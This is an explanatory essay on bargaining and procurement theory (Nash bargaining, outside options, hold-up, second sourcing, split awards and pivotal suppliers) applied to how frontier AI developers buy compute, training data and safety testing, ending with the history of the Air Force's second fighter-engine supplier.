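# Keeping credible outside options when buying frontier AI compute, data and safety services

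## What an outside option is and when it changes a price

An outside option is the best deal a party to a negotiation could get by leaving it for good. A house seller with a firm offer from a second buyer has one, and so does a company that could move its computing work to another provider if its current one charges too much. Economists have studied how such alternatives affect the terms of a deal since John Nash's papers on bargaining in the early 1950s. Their main result is that many real alternatives don't change the price at all, which is worse for buyers than common sense would suggest. This matters to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), because they buy on an enormous scale from relatively few suppliers.

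Developers' biggest purchase is computing power. A developer can buy or lease AI chips, or rent time on chips that a cloud company owns and runs. There are a few chip families, each with a shared design and software: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs. Anthropic buys from nearly every kind of seller. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) described an agreement for up to a million TPUs, in addition to Anthropic's capacity from Amazon and the Nvidia chips it uses. Its suppliers also include two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* adds equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, and capacity from xAI, which builds rival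 models. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. A few developers also have an in-house option, meaning they can make the product or do the work themselves. Google is a clear example, because it designs the TPU and trains its own models on it.

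Training data come from a different set of firms. Mercor, Surge and similar brokers recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to write difficult prompts and grade a model's answers, as Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes. Vendors also build practice environments where a model learns by repeated attempts, such as a working copy of PowerPoint with an expert's marking scheme. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that, for coding exercises, they pay large sums for companies' existing code, including its bugs and the engineers' fixes. Safety testing comes from external evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or audit its safety practices. They may be firms, non-profit groups or government institutes, and some charge no fee and need only access to the model.

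### Nash's rule

Suppose a lab wants a block of computing capacity that is worth 100 to the lab and costs the supplier 40 to provide. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal, so they are negotiating only over how to divide the gain of 60.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), sets out Nash's solution for two fully rational bargainers of equal skill. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each measured from what that side gets if they fail to agree. At a price p, the lab gains 100 − p and the supplier gains p − 40. If failure leaves both with nothing, the product (100 − p)(p − 40) is largest at p = 70, where each side gains 30. The supplier's 30 is its rent, the part of the price above the least it would accept to supply.

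Now suppose the lab's old contract keeps running on the old terms during the renewal talks and yields 20. Economists call this a disagreement payoff, which is what a party gets while the negotiation is stalled but not abandoned. The product becomes (80 − p)(p − 40), and its maximum moves to a price of 60. The lab's gain at that price equals its 20 plus half of the remaining 40. In general, the price falls by half of any disagreement payoff the lab has and rises by half of any the supplier has.

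For a long time, economists used to apply the same formula to outside offers, such as one from a rival cloud. If the lab could gain 20 by going elsewhere, the formula would give a price of 60.

### Why leaving is different from waiting

The mistake shows up only when someone writes down how the haggling proceeds. In the standard model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, one side names a price, and the other accepts it or refuses and names another. Each refusal takes time, and both sides would rather have the same deal sooner. Neither can credibly hold out for more than the other would concede to avoid the next round, so each offer gives the other side exactly what refusing and waiting would be worth to it. If a share δ of the deal's value survives each round of delay, the side that makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the gain. With δ at 0.9 and the supplier going first, the supplier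 gets about 31.6 of the 60 units and the lab gets 28.4. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 30 each, which is Nash's answer. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) proves this link between the bargaining game and Nash's answer for two versions of the game, one in which impatience pushes the parties to agree and one in which they fear that the talks will break down.

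Suppose that after refusing an offer, the lab can leave for good and take an alternative worth 20. The supplier asks 70 and the lab threatens to leave, but it would get only 20 by leaving, compared with 30 by staying. The supplier knows the lab would be worse off if it carried out the threat, so the price stays at 70.

An alternative worth 45 does lower the price, to 55, because the lab would leave if the supplier didn't match it. At 55 the lab has no reason to leave, so the supplier has no reason to lower the price further. This is the outside option principle: an outside option sets a floor under what its holder gets and otherwise has no effect. Under the other rule, the supplier would also give up half of the remaining 15, and the price would be 47.5.

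| What the alternative is worth to the lab | Price if it is a disagreement payoff | Price if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 70 |
| 30 | 55 | 70 |
| 45 | 47.5 | 55 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 |

A disagreement payoff and an outside option differ in when they pay. A disagreement payoff arrives each day the talks continue, which makes it easier for the lab to wait and strengthens its position each time it refuses an offer. An outside option pays only after the lab has left and the bargaining is over. The same spare chips at a rival cloud can serve as either. If the lab can rent them by the month and keep talking, even a modest number helps a little. If the rival cloud requires a multi-year contract that would end the talks, the chips help only if that contract beats what the lab could get by staying.

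Even a weak alternative is worth something to a lab when talks could easily collapse because of an event that neither side chose, such as a change of owner or an order from a regulator. The lab would then fall back on whatever it could find. Binmore and colleagues show in their survey that this fallback enters Nash's formula, with a weight that grows with the risk of breakdown relative to the cost of delay. If a lab has a fallback of 20, the supplier has none, and the monthly risk of breakdown equals the monthly rate at which both sides discount delay, then half of the 20 counts and the price is 65.

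Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two rules in the laboratory in *An outside option experiment*. The older rule treats the outside option as the disagreement payoff. Under the strategic rule, which came from the strategic game, the option doesn't affect the final deal unless the bargainer would then go elsewhere. Only options too poor to take separate the rules cleanly, because the older rule predicts that such options improve the bargainer's deal, while the strategic rule predicts no change. The strategic rule performed well.

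Four years later, Kahn and Munighan (1993) ran a broader test in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varying the discount factors, the outside options, the chance of termination and the order of moves in every combination. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes often wasted part of the gain. Players without an outside option asked for more than they should have, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of the effect but to be wary of the sharp threshold at 30.

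### What makes a threat credible, and what it is worth

A threat to leave is credible if the party would gain by carrying it out and the other side knows this. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), stressed how hard it is to bind oneself to a take-it-or-leave-it position, and theorists have since tended to discount threats that a rational party would drop when the time came to act. The result is somewhat fragile because it depends on when a party can leave. In the model above, the lab can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the supplier always has a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked studied a version in which a bargainer can leave right after the other side refuses an offer, as a trader might by hanging up the telephone. He found some equilibria in which a threat that "this is my last offer" works and others in which it fails.

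Few alternatives are certain. Suppose the alternative worth 45 has only a 60% chance of working and is worth nothing if it fails. It might fail because the lab's software may not run well on the other supplier's chips. If the lab has to leave before it finds out, the alternative is worth 27 on average, which is less than 30, so the price stays at 70. The alternative lowers the price only if its chance of working is above two in three. At 80%, it is worth 36 and the price falls to 64.

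If the lab tests the other chips before the talks and the supplier sees the result, the price is 55 six times in ten and 70 four times in ten, for an average of 61. Without the test, the alternative left the price at 70. The test therefore saves the lab 9 on average, which is the most the lab should pay for it.

The figure of 30 also depends on how badly the lab needs the capacity, because the more patient side gets more in the alternating-offers model. If the lab discounts delay at twice the supplier's rate, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a model, its share of the 60 units falls to 20 and it pays 80. The doubtful alternative worth 27 then becomes a credible threat and lowers the price to 73. Impatient buyers pay more, but they can benefit from a mediocre alternative that would not lower the price for a more patient buyer.

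Keeping an alternative available costs money, because engineers have to maintain a second version of the software and somebody has to pay for the capacity to run it. For the lab that would otherwise pay 70, the certain alternative worth 45 saves 15, so the lab should spend at most 15 on it. If the lab spends 10, it ends up 5 ahead, but the supplier receives 15 less, and the 10 has only improved the lab's bargaining position. Both would do better if the supplier offered a price of 62 at the start and the lab didn't build the alternative, provided that each could trust the other to keep to the deal.

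People may also resent the manoeuvre. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option to improve his bargaining position. Under standard theory, he should. They hypothesised that a buyer who saw the investment as opportunistic would feel less goodwill towards him, and the results broadly supported this. It is hard to say how far the finding carries over from individuals in a laboratory to procurement departments, but companies that depend on each other for years have their own reasons to avoid looking opportunistic.

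A lab with no alternative has an incentive to pretend it has one, and a supplier that understands this will discount claims alone. According to the survey's treatment of incomplete information, a strong bargainer has to show its strength by doing something that would be too costly for a weak one to imitate. A lab could do this by running real work on a second chip family, but not by issuing a press release about a partnership.

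### The supplier's alternatives

Everything so far applies to the supplier too. If another lab has offered 80 for the same capacity, the supplier can earn 40 above its costs by selling to that lab, which beats the 30 it would earn at a price of 70. This lab must now pay at least 80 and keeps at most 20. If the other lab had offered 65, the price would still be 70.

If both sides have good alternatives, they may not trade. A lab that can get 45 elsewhere will pay no more than 55, and a supplier with a bid of 80 will take no less than 80, so they do not make a deal. That is the sensible outcome, since their alternatives give them 85 in total and a deal with each other would give them only 60 to share.

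A second buyer's effect on the price depends on whether the seller can make the two buyers bid against each other. Binmore and colleagues compare several ways in which one seller might deal with two buyers. When the seller announces prices to both at once and both can answer with bids, a second lab that values the capacity at 80 pushes the price to about 80, and one that values it at less than 70 has no effect. When the seller can speak to only one buyer at a time, the price returns to about 70, as if the second lab did not exist, because breaking off talks with the first lab only starts another round of haggling and does not secure a bid. A supplier with a queue of customers is therefore in a stronger position if it can make them bid against one another, so a lab has an interest in bargaining privately.

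An outside option can even hurt its owner. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, considers a seller who does not know how much the buyer values the good. A buyer with a low valuation can show it by answering slowly. If the seller can break off and sell on the spot market, answering slowly becomes risky, and the low-value buyer can no longer rely on it. The high-value buyer then has more to gain from posing as a low-value one and no longer accepts the seller's offers immediately, which leaves the seller worse off than without the spot market. The model is a special case, but it is a reason not to assume that every extra alternative helps.

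### Four conditions for a credible alternative

Whether an AI developer's alternative is worth 45, 27 or nothing depends on its technical fit, its available capacity, the time needed to switch and the developer's contractual freedom to leave.

Technical fit means the substitute does the job. A second source is another supplier that can deliver the same product or a substitute for it. Two clouds that rent out the same Nvidia chip come close to this, but two chip families do not, because engineers have to rewrite and retune software for each. This work is often a specific investment, which means spending that is worth much less if the relationship with one partner ends. It exposes the lab to hold-up, where the partner demands better terms after the lab has spent the money. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips side by side, which it calls a "multi-platform approach" according to Observer.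 This is a way to establish fit before negotiations begin.

The alternative supplier also needs capacity to sell. Anthropic told prospective investors that demand for advanced AI was likely to exceed supply and would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. In such a market, a buyer with five qualified suppliers may have no outside option. The buyer is in the worst position when one supplier is pivotal, meaning that the others could not meet the buyer's need even if they sold everything they have. Some buyers try to preserve capacity through a split award, which divides a purchase between two or more suppliers in stated shares, but they usually give up part of a volume discount to do so.

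An alternative is worth less the longer the lab needs to switch to it. If each month of delay reduces its value by 2, an alternative worth 45 on the day it starts is worth 29 to a lab that needs eight months to move, and the supplier can ignore it. Delay is one part of the switching cost, which is the money, time and lost performance involved in moving to another supplier. Unlike the cost of maintaining an alternative, the lab incurs the switching cost only if it moves, but the supplier subtracts it from the alternative's value in advance. A total switching cost of 10 reduces that value from 45 to 35 and makes the price 65. If the switching cost is 15, the threat to leave no longer affects the price.

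Lastly, the lab has to be free to leave. Under a take-or-pay commitment, a lab must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, so it still owes the money if it leaves. Anthropic expected to spend $518 billion or more over a decade, and about 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, according to figures published by CNA. Its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, were largely cancelable on 90 days' notice. Other dealings with the same supplier can also make it harder to leave. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's investors and rivals as well as its suppliers, and 47% of its sales in 2025 went through their clouds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A dispute over chip prices could affect those other dealings. A right of first refusal entitles a supplier to take a piece of business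 before the buyer may give it to someone else, so a rival that expects the incumbent to use that right has little reason to spend months preparing an offer.

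## Procurement theory: hold-up, second sources and concentrated suppliers

The bargaining example in the previous section treated the lab's alternatives and the supplier's costs as fixed. Both change after the contract is signed, because at least one side usually has to spend money it can't get back. A buyer with ten possible suppliers in January may have only one by June, and a supplier that could have refused a low price in January may by then have to accept it. Economists worked out most of this theory between 1978 and 1990, using examples from printing, car making and defence.

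### How hold-up works

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained hold-up with the example of a printer who buys a press, installs it and rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The printer just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment costs another $4,000 a day. The press would earn him $1,000 a day if he moved it elsewhere. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it where it stands.

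Before buying the press, the printer would refuse anything below $5,500. Afterwards he has to pay the $4,000 whether or not he rents out the press, and his best alternative is the second publisher's $3,500. The first publisher can now claim a bad year and offer slightly more than $3,500. The printer will accept, although he then loses almost $2,000 a day on the investment. Without a second publisher, he would accept anything above $2,500, the running cost plus what the press could earn elsewhere, so the first publisher could take up to $3,000 a day from him.

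The printer earned no rent at $5,500 when he signed the contract, because he wouldn't have agreed to less. Once the press is in place, $2,000 of that price is rent, or $3,000 if there is no second publisher. Klein and colleagues called the $3,000 a quasi-rent and distinguished it from a monopolist's profit. A dozen printers may have competed for the job, and the publisher gains power over this one only because the press is expensive to move.

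The printer can do the same to the publisher. A daily newspaper can't find another press by tomorrow morning, so the printer might report breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. He could even threaten to remove the press. That would break the contract, but the threat is credible because a newspaper loses a great deal in a few days without printing, and a lawsuit takes much longer. According to Klein and colleagues, this may be why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers, who can wait and use a press anywhere in the country, generally don't. A lab's computing work probably varies in a similar way, since some research experiments can wait for a new supplier but service to paying customers can't.

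Fear of hold-up is expensive even if no hold-up ever occurs. The publisher may pay for a standby press that he wouldn't otherwise need, and both buyers and suppliers hold larger inventories and choose less specialised equipment. A lab makes the same kind of sacrifice when it writes its software to run on several chip families and so gets a little less performance from each.

Competition for the original contract doesn't prevent hold-up. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, observed that even when many firms bid for a job, the winner and the buyer soon depend on each other if the job requires specific investments. The supplier's equipment is worth much less to anyone else, and the buyer would have to pay more for the same thing from a firm without it. Specific investments also include what people learn on the job. Williamson borrowed an example from Michael Polanyi, who had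 watched a Hungarian factory try to use an imported machine for blowing lamp bulbs. The machine didn't produce a single flawless bulb for a year, although an identical one was working well in Germany. A lab that moves to a new chip family or data vendor leaves behind some knowledge of this kind.

### Long contracts protect the investment and close the exit

The printer can protect itself with a long take-or-pay contract at $5,500 a day. The publisher then can't gain by threatening to leave, so the printer can safely buy the press. Non-cancelable computing contracts, which make up much of Anthropic's planned spending, protect investments in data centres in the same way.

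If another printer with a newer press offered the same service for $4,500 a day, a publisher without the contract could switch and save $1,000 a day, or use the offer to make the first printer lower his price. Under the contract, he already owes the first printer $5,500 a day, so switching would add $4,500 to his costs. The clause that stops him from exploiting the first printer therefore also stops him from benefiting from the competing offer.

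A fee for leaving is one compromise. If the publisher can leave by paying $2,000 a day for the rest of the term, the printer can rent the press to the second publisher for $3,500 and still break even. The first publisher will then leave only if another printer charges less than $3,500. The fee protects the printer's whole investment but still lets the publisher leave for a much cheaper rival. To set the fee, both sides must know what the press would earn from another customer, and the equivalent figure for a large AI data centre is hard to predict several years ahead.

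In the best-known case in this literature, General Motors gave up its outside options in 1919 by agreeing to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. GM wanted Fisher to invest in the stamping machines needed for closed metal bodies. To stop Fisher from exploiting GM's commitment, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, excluding interest on capital from the cost. It also barred Fisher from charging GM more than it charged other car makers for similar bodies, or more than the average market price, and sent disputes to arbitration.

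Demand then grew much faster than either side expected, and by 1924 more than 65% of GM's cars had closed bodies. Fisher was making many more bodies with each dollar of capital, but the 17.6% margin, which had to cover its capital costs, stayed the same. GM thought it was paying too much. Fisher also refused to build plants next to GM's assembly plants, although GM considered this necessary for efficient production. GM had bought 60% of Fisher in 1919, but the Fisher brothers had apparently kept control. In 1926 GM completed a merger with the rest of the company.

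Ronald Coase and other economists later re-examined the historical record and disputed that Fisher had held GM up. The case is therefore weak evidence that hold-up is common, but it still shows a difficulty with any long contract. A promise to buy from only one supplier is easy to write and enforce, but nobody can be sure that a price set today will still be reasonable after five years of growth. The buyer gives up its alternatives when it signs and gets much less certain protection in return.

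Williamson thought that long contracts were bound to have such gaps. The parties can't foresee everything that might happen, and often they can't tell how best to respond until it does. If circumstances change and one side proposes a sensible adjustment, the other can demand most of the gain for agreeing to it. Some useful adjustments lead to expensive haggling, and others never come up because the side that would propose them expects to lose the benefit. A lab with a five-year contract for one generation of chips would face this problem if it wanted to exchange them for the next generation after two years.

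Courts can be slow to compensate buyers when a supplier breaks a contract. In the 1970s, the engineering company Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. According to Klein and colleagues, the courts still hadn't decided the customers' lawsuits nearly three years later, and customers who had settled had accepted substantially less than the contracts promised. The economist Paul Joskow thought the parties had anticipated the risk of cancellation, so it may not have been opportunism.

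Companies often rely on the prospect of future business instead. A buyer can pay a supplier enough above its costs each year that the supplier would lose more if the relationship ended than it could gain by exploiting the buyer once. If a supplier could extract 100 once and discounts future income at 10% a year, a premium of about 10 a year, paid indefinitely, is enough to deter it. The arrangement breaks down if both sides know when the relationship will end, because the supplier has nothing to lose in the last year. A lab that keeps announcing new suppliers may weaken this incentive, since its existing supplier will expect less business later.

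### What changes when the buyer owns the equipment

Klein and colleagues expected firms to buy or merge with their partners when specific investments were large. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out that this didn't explain why ownership would help. If a publisher buys a printing company, the printer becomes an employee but is as self-interested as before. They argued that ownership helps because the owner has the right to decide everything the contract doesn't mention. If a contract covers one print run and the publisher then wants another, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

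In their model, two managers make investments that no contract can specify. They later negotiate over how to use the equipment, and each gets half of the gains from agreeing. They always reach a deal, but what each would get without a deal affects how much each invests beforehand.

Suppose a lab can spend 35 to adapt its software to a supplier's chips. The work would add 50 to the value of their deal but only 10 to what the lab would get if the talks failed. If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, the lab receives half of the 50 and half of the 10, or 30 in total. That is less than the 35 it would spend, so it doesn't do the work, even though the two sides together would gain 15. If the lab owned the equipment, it could use the software without the supplier's cooperation, and the work might add 30 to what it would get without a deal. The lab would then receive 40 and go ahead.

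This assumes the lab's fallback is a disagreement payoff. If the fallback were instead an outside option too poor to take, the lab would receive 25 whether or not it owned the equipment, and wouldn't do the work. Ownership therefore helps most when it lets the lab keep working during a dispute.

Buying a supplier also has a drawback, because every right the buyer gains is one the supplier loses. Grossman and Hart imagined a power station next to a coal mine. If the power station owns the mine, it can order coal with little ash. If the mine owns the power station, it can make the station adapt its boiler to burn coal with more ash. Whichever manager loses control has less reason to invest, so the company whose investment depends more on these decisions should own both. If each company cares mainly about how its own equipment is used, they should remain separate.

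A buyer can also make part of what it needs and buy the rest. Beladi and Mukherjee (2008), in *Strategic bi-sourcing*, studied a manufacturer that can make a component only at a higher cost than its outside supplier. Making some itself can still be profitable because it leads the supplier to charge less for the rest. In-house production also continues while the two sides negotiate the price, so by the previous section's reasoning even a small amount may help the buyer. An in-house chip may therefore be worth making even if it is worse than the one the lab buys.

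### Why a supplier might invite a competitor

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a monopolist with a new product can gain from having a second source compete with it later. Customers often have to spend money before they can use a new product, and the monopolist can raise the price once they have done so. Customers who expect this may not adopt the product. By committing itself to future competition, the monopolist assures them that the price will stay low.

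Suppose a new chip is worth 50 to a lab in each of two years and costs 10 a year to supply. The lab has to spend 70 on software to use it. The supplier would charge 50 in the second year, because the lab would already have spent the 70. The lab would therefore agree to use the chip only if the supplier paid it 20 in the first year. The supplier would be reluctant to pay customers to take its chips, because some would take the money and never write the software. But if the supplier licenses a competitor that will drive the second-year price down to 10, the lab can expect to gain 40 that year. The lab will then pay 20 for the first year, and the supplier will earn 10 instead of nothing.

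If the software cost only 20, the supplier wouldn't need a competitor. It could charge 30 in the first year and 50 in the second, for a profit of 60. With a competitor, it could charge 70 in the first year and make no profit in the second, for the same total profit. This fits Farrell and Gallini's finding that the commitment helps the monopolist when setup costs are large, but that the monopolist can typically earn as much without it when they are small.

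The lab should therefore ask for a second source before it writes the software, while the supplier still needs to win its business and may accept competition to do so. A year later, the supplier would gain nothing by agreeing.

### Learning costs and split awards

Governments that buy weapons often have one company develop a system and then bring in another to compete for part of the production. The developer has a cost advantage because costs usually fall as workers gain experience. Suppose its cost per unit has fallen from 100 to 80 during the first batch, while a second company would start at 95. In an auction for the remaining units, the developer can win with a bid just under 95 and keep almost 15 on each. Competition has lowered the price only to the second company's cost. A bigger first batch would reduce the developer's costs further, but it may not reduce the price.

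*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) derives the cheapest contract for a government buying a new system from a developer that alone knows its own costs. The developer has an incentive to overstate those costs, which the best contracts counter partly by threatening to stop production. If the developer reports high costs, the government really does end production of the new system and buy an existing alternative that costs even more than that. This looks wasteful, but it means that a developer with low costs risks losing the remaining work if it exaggerates them. The alternative is therefore useful to the government despite its higher cost.

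A buyer can also divide an order between two companies from the start, though suppliers may like this more than the buyer does. Suppose either company can fill the whole order at a cost of 100, or half of it at a cost of 45. If the winner gets everything, competition lowers the price to about 100. If the buyer is willing to split the order, each company can ask 110 for the whole and 55 for half. The buyer then pays 110 for two halves, about 10 more than it would pay a single winner, even though the two halves together cost only 90 to produce. Each company makes a profit of 10, and neither gains by undercutting the other, because taking the whole order for slightly less than 110 would earn a profit of slightly less than 10.

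Suppliers can collude on split awards without talking to each other. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) finds that when suppliers know each other's costs, split awards can be both efficient and strongly collusive. *Coordination in Split Award Auctions* (Anton and Yao, 1992) covers the case where suppliers' costs are private. The price of a split is the sum of two bids, so either supplier can prevent a split by asking a very high price for its share. The suppliers end up coordinating on a split price that doesn't depend on their private cost information.

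Secrecy may weaken this coordination. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, an empirical study of defence contracts, adopts the theoretical prediction that split production strongly encourages collusion unless the bidders are unsure of each other's costs. This uncertainty is most likely when the technology is sophisticated and production has only just begun. A lab therefore has some reason to keep one chip supplier from learning what another charges, and to be more wary of splitting orders for mature products.

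Split-award auctions, in which each supplier bids one price for the whole order and another for half, can save the buyer money. *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) considers cases in which nobody knows beforehand whether one supplier or two would be cheaper, and the buyer takes the cheapest combination of bids. Compared with an auction for the whole order only, the buyer pays less when it ends up splitting the order and more when it doesn't, so it saves on average if a split is likely enough. A high price for the whole order therefore doesn't by itself show that the auction has failed, since the buyer may have saved more in the cases where it split the order.

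Officials had complained that some companies "bid to lose", asking a high price for the whole order so they could settle comfortably for a share. Anton and colleagues found several features consistent with this in the bids for one US defence programme, though they warned against concluding much from a single programme. In their model, the buyer can still be better off when companies bid this way, because the buyer splits the order only when that costs less than using one supplier.

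A buyer might also accept a higher price now to have two suppliers later. Anton and Yao noted in 1989 that a buyer could prefer a split award because of its effect on suppliers' earlier investment. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* analysed two rounds of purchasing in which companies pay to enter and their costs fall with experience. Splitting the first order lowered the total expected cost in some cases, because a company that expects to win nothing won't pay to enter, and one that won nothing in the first round may be too far behind to compete in the second.

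### When suppliers merge

The number of suppliers is a poor measure of their power. Suppose a lab would gain 60 from dealing with two suppliers, 50 from dealing with only one of them, and nothing with neither, all before paying them. For simplicity, the suppliers have no costs. The lab bargains with each supplier separately, and the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally. If talks with one supplier fail, the lab still has its deal with the other and loses only 10. Each negotiation therefore has only 10 to divide, so each supplier gets 5 and the lab keeps 50.

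If the suppliers merge, the lab has nothing to fall back on when talks fail. The merged company and the lab split the full 60, and each gets 30. The suppliers' combined income has tripled, although their product and costs haven't changed.

Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky analysed the general case in 1988 and found that suppliers gain from merging when their products are substitutes, as they are here, but lose when the products are complements. Suppose one supplier sells chips and the other sells the networking equipment that connects them, and the lab gains 60 from having both but only 10 from having one without the other. Each supplier can then deprive the lab of 50 by walking away, so each gets half of that, 25, and the lab keeps 10. If they merged, they would get 30 together instead of 50. A lab should therefore worry when two chip makers merge, but might welcome a merger between companies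 whose products are complements.

The figure of 5 assumes that the remaining supplier won't raise its price if the other one leaves. In 2003, Roman Inderst and Christian Wey studied mergers where a supplier's contract terms can change if the buyer's deal with another supplier breaks down. In the substitutes example, a supplier left alone with the lab would demand half of the 50. That would leave the lab with only 25, so it has to pay more to keep both suppliers, and each gets about 11.7. The merger still raises the suppliers' combined income, from about 23 to 30, but by much less than if the remaining supplier's price were fixed. A second supplier therefore protects the lab better if its price is already in a signed contract when the first one threatens to leave.

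### Pivotal suppliers

A lab can fully replace a supplier only if the others have enough capacity between them. Suppose a lab needs 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity the data centres use, and three suppliers have 5, 4 and 3 gigawatts to sell. Together they have 12 gigawatts, but the lab can get only 7 without the largest supplier, 8 without the second largest and 9 without the smallest. Each supplier is pivotal because the lab can't get all 10 gigawatts without it, so each can demand a high price for the capacity that the others can't replace.

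If a fourth supplier offers 5 gigawatts, the total rises to 17. The lab can then lose any one of the four and still get at least 12, so none of them is pivotal.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, barely reflects how much has changed. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in percent, so it is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal suppliers. Measured by capacity, it is about 3,470 with three suppliers and about 2,600 with four. Both figures exceed 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated. The index leaves out how much the buyer needs, so it can rank markets in the wrong order.

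| Capacity for sale, in gigawatts, when the lab needs 10 | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Pivotal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 and 3 | about 3,470 | all three |
| 5, 5, 4 and 3 | about 2,600 | none |
| 10 and 10 | 5,000 | none |
| ten suppliers with 1 each | 1,000 | all ten |

Regulators developed the pivotal-supplier test for electricity markets. Electricity is expensive to store, and most households don't use less of it when the wholesale price jumps. On a hot afternoon when almost every power station is running, even a small generating company can be indispensable. In 2004 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity sales in the United States, adopted the test and a market-share test as its two initial screens for companies that want to sell at market prices.

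The test does not account for suppliers acting together. With four suppliers, the lab could get only 7 gigawatts if both of the largest withheld their capacity. Of the six possible pairs, only the two smallest suppliers could leave together without causing a shortage. PJM, the largest American grid operator, uses a stricter version of the test that removes three suppliers at a time.

The test should count only capacity that meets the previous section's conditions for a credible alternative. If the fourth supplier's 5 gigawatts would take two years to become usable, the other three are still pivotal today.

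The lab can also escape this position by needing less compute. If it could postpone 3 of its 10 gigawatts, none of the original three suppliers would still be pivotal, because any two could provide the remaining 7. A more efficient model or a slower schedule can therefore improve a lab's bargaining position as much as a new supplier can.

### When one supplier is better

A second source isn't worth having if production is much cheaper at large scale. Suppose one company can fill an order at a cost of 100, but two companies would each spend 60 to fill half of it. Splitting the order adds 20 to the cost of production, so it pays only if competition lowers the suppliers' profits by more than 20. The buyer could avoid the extra cost by giving the whole order to one company and keeping the other as a threat, but a company that never gets an order has little reason to keep capacity ready, and the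 first supplier can see that this weakens the threat.

Using two suppliers can be too expensive even if producing at larger scale isn't cheaper. Each supplier may need its own factory, test equipment and staff, and somebody has to transfer the technology to the newcomer. An AI lab would pay for much of this duplication itself, by maintaining its software for two chip families or checking that two data vendors grade answers the same way. These costs are roughly the same whether the second source provides 5% of what the lab needs or 50%, so small buyers can afford fewer alternatives than large ones.

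The third case for a single supplier is that its investment may matter more than its price. Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, studied multistage defence procurement and found that a second source was often of limited value and in many cases lowered the expected benefit to society. A developer that expects to lose part of the production to a rival expects less profit, so it has less reason to invest in a better design.

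Suppose an improvement would cost the developer 20 and be worth 50 to the buyer, and that the developer could charge 25 for it if it kept all the production. The developer would make the improvement and earn 5, and the buyer would gain 25. If there is an even chance that a second company will take over production, the developer can expect only 12.5 and won't make the improvement. The buyer then loses its gain of 25, so a second source leaves it better off only if it saves more than 25 on the price.

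Investment in capacity raises the same problem. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* considers a buyer that is fairly sure of its current needs but unsure of its future ones. The option to switch later is valuable to this buyer, but it reduces the existing supplier's expected profit, and that supplier must decide early how much capacity to build. This could be a serious drawback for a lab whose main problem is a shortage of computing power, because a supplier that expects to lose the lab's business in two years may build less, leaving the lab with a lower price but too few chips. A lab can reduce the risk by guaranteeing each supplier a minimum volume and opening only the rest to competition, but it can then no longer threaten to move the guaranteed volume elsewhere.

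## Jet engines, microprocessors and federal computers: what second sources achieved

The US Air Force ran into most of these trade-offs when it bought engines for its F-15 and F-16 fighters. From the early 1970s Pratt and Whitney was the only company that made them, and by the end of the decade the Air Force badly wanted another supplier. *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes, 1987), a sympathetic history by an Air Force colonel, describes how the relationship broke down. The F100 engine stalled in flight and its turbines failed. The Air Force was partly to blame, because it had demanded as much thrust as possible and hadn't written durability into the contract. But Pratt earned hundreds of millions of dollars from improvement work and spare parts, so it had little financial reason to fix the problems quickly. Senior officers also believed that Pratt had agreed to share the cost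 of a digital control that would make the engine safer. After they got their $40 million share from Congress, Pratt told them the project would actually cost $100 million.

### How the Air Force got a second engine

General Electric had lost the original contest but had another engine it could adapt for fighters. After contentious hearings in 1979, Congress paid for the work. Bolkcom (2009), in *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*, puts the cost of developing GE's engine, the F110, at over $376 million. The Pentagon spent another $600 million improving the F100 to make it more competitive. The rivalry therefore cost the government nearly $1 billion in development, most of which went to the incumbent.

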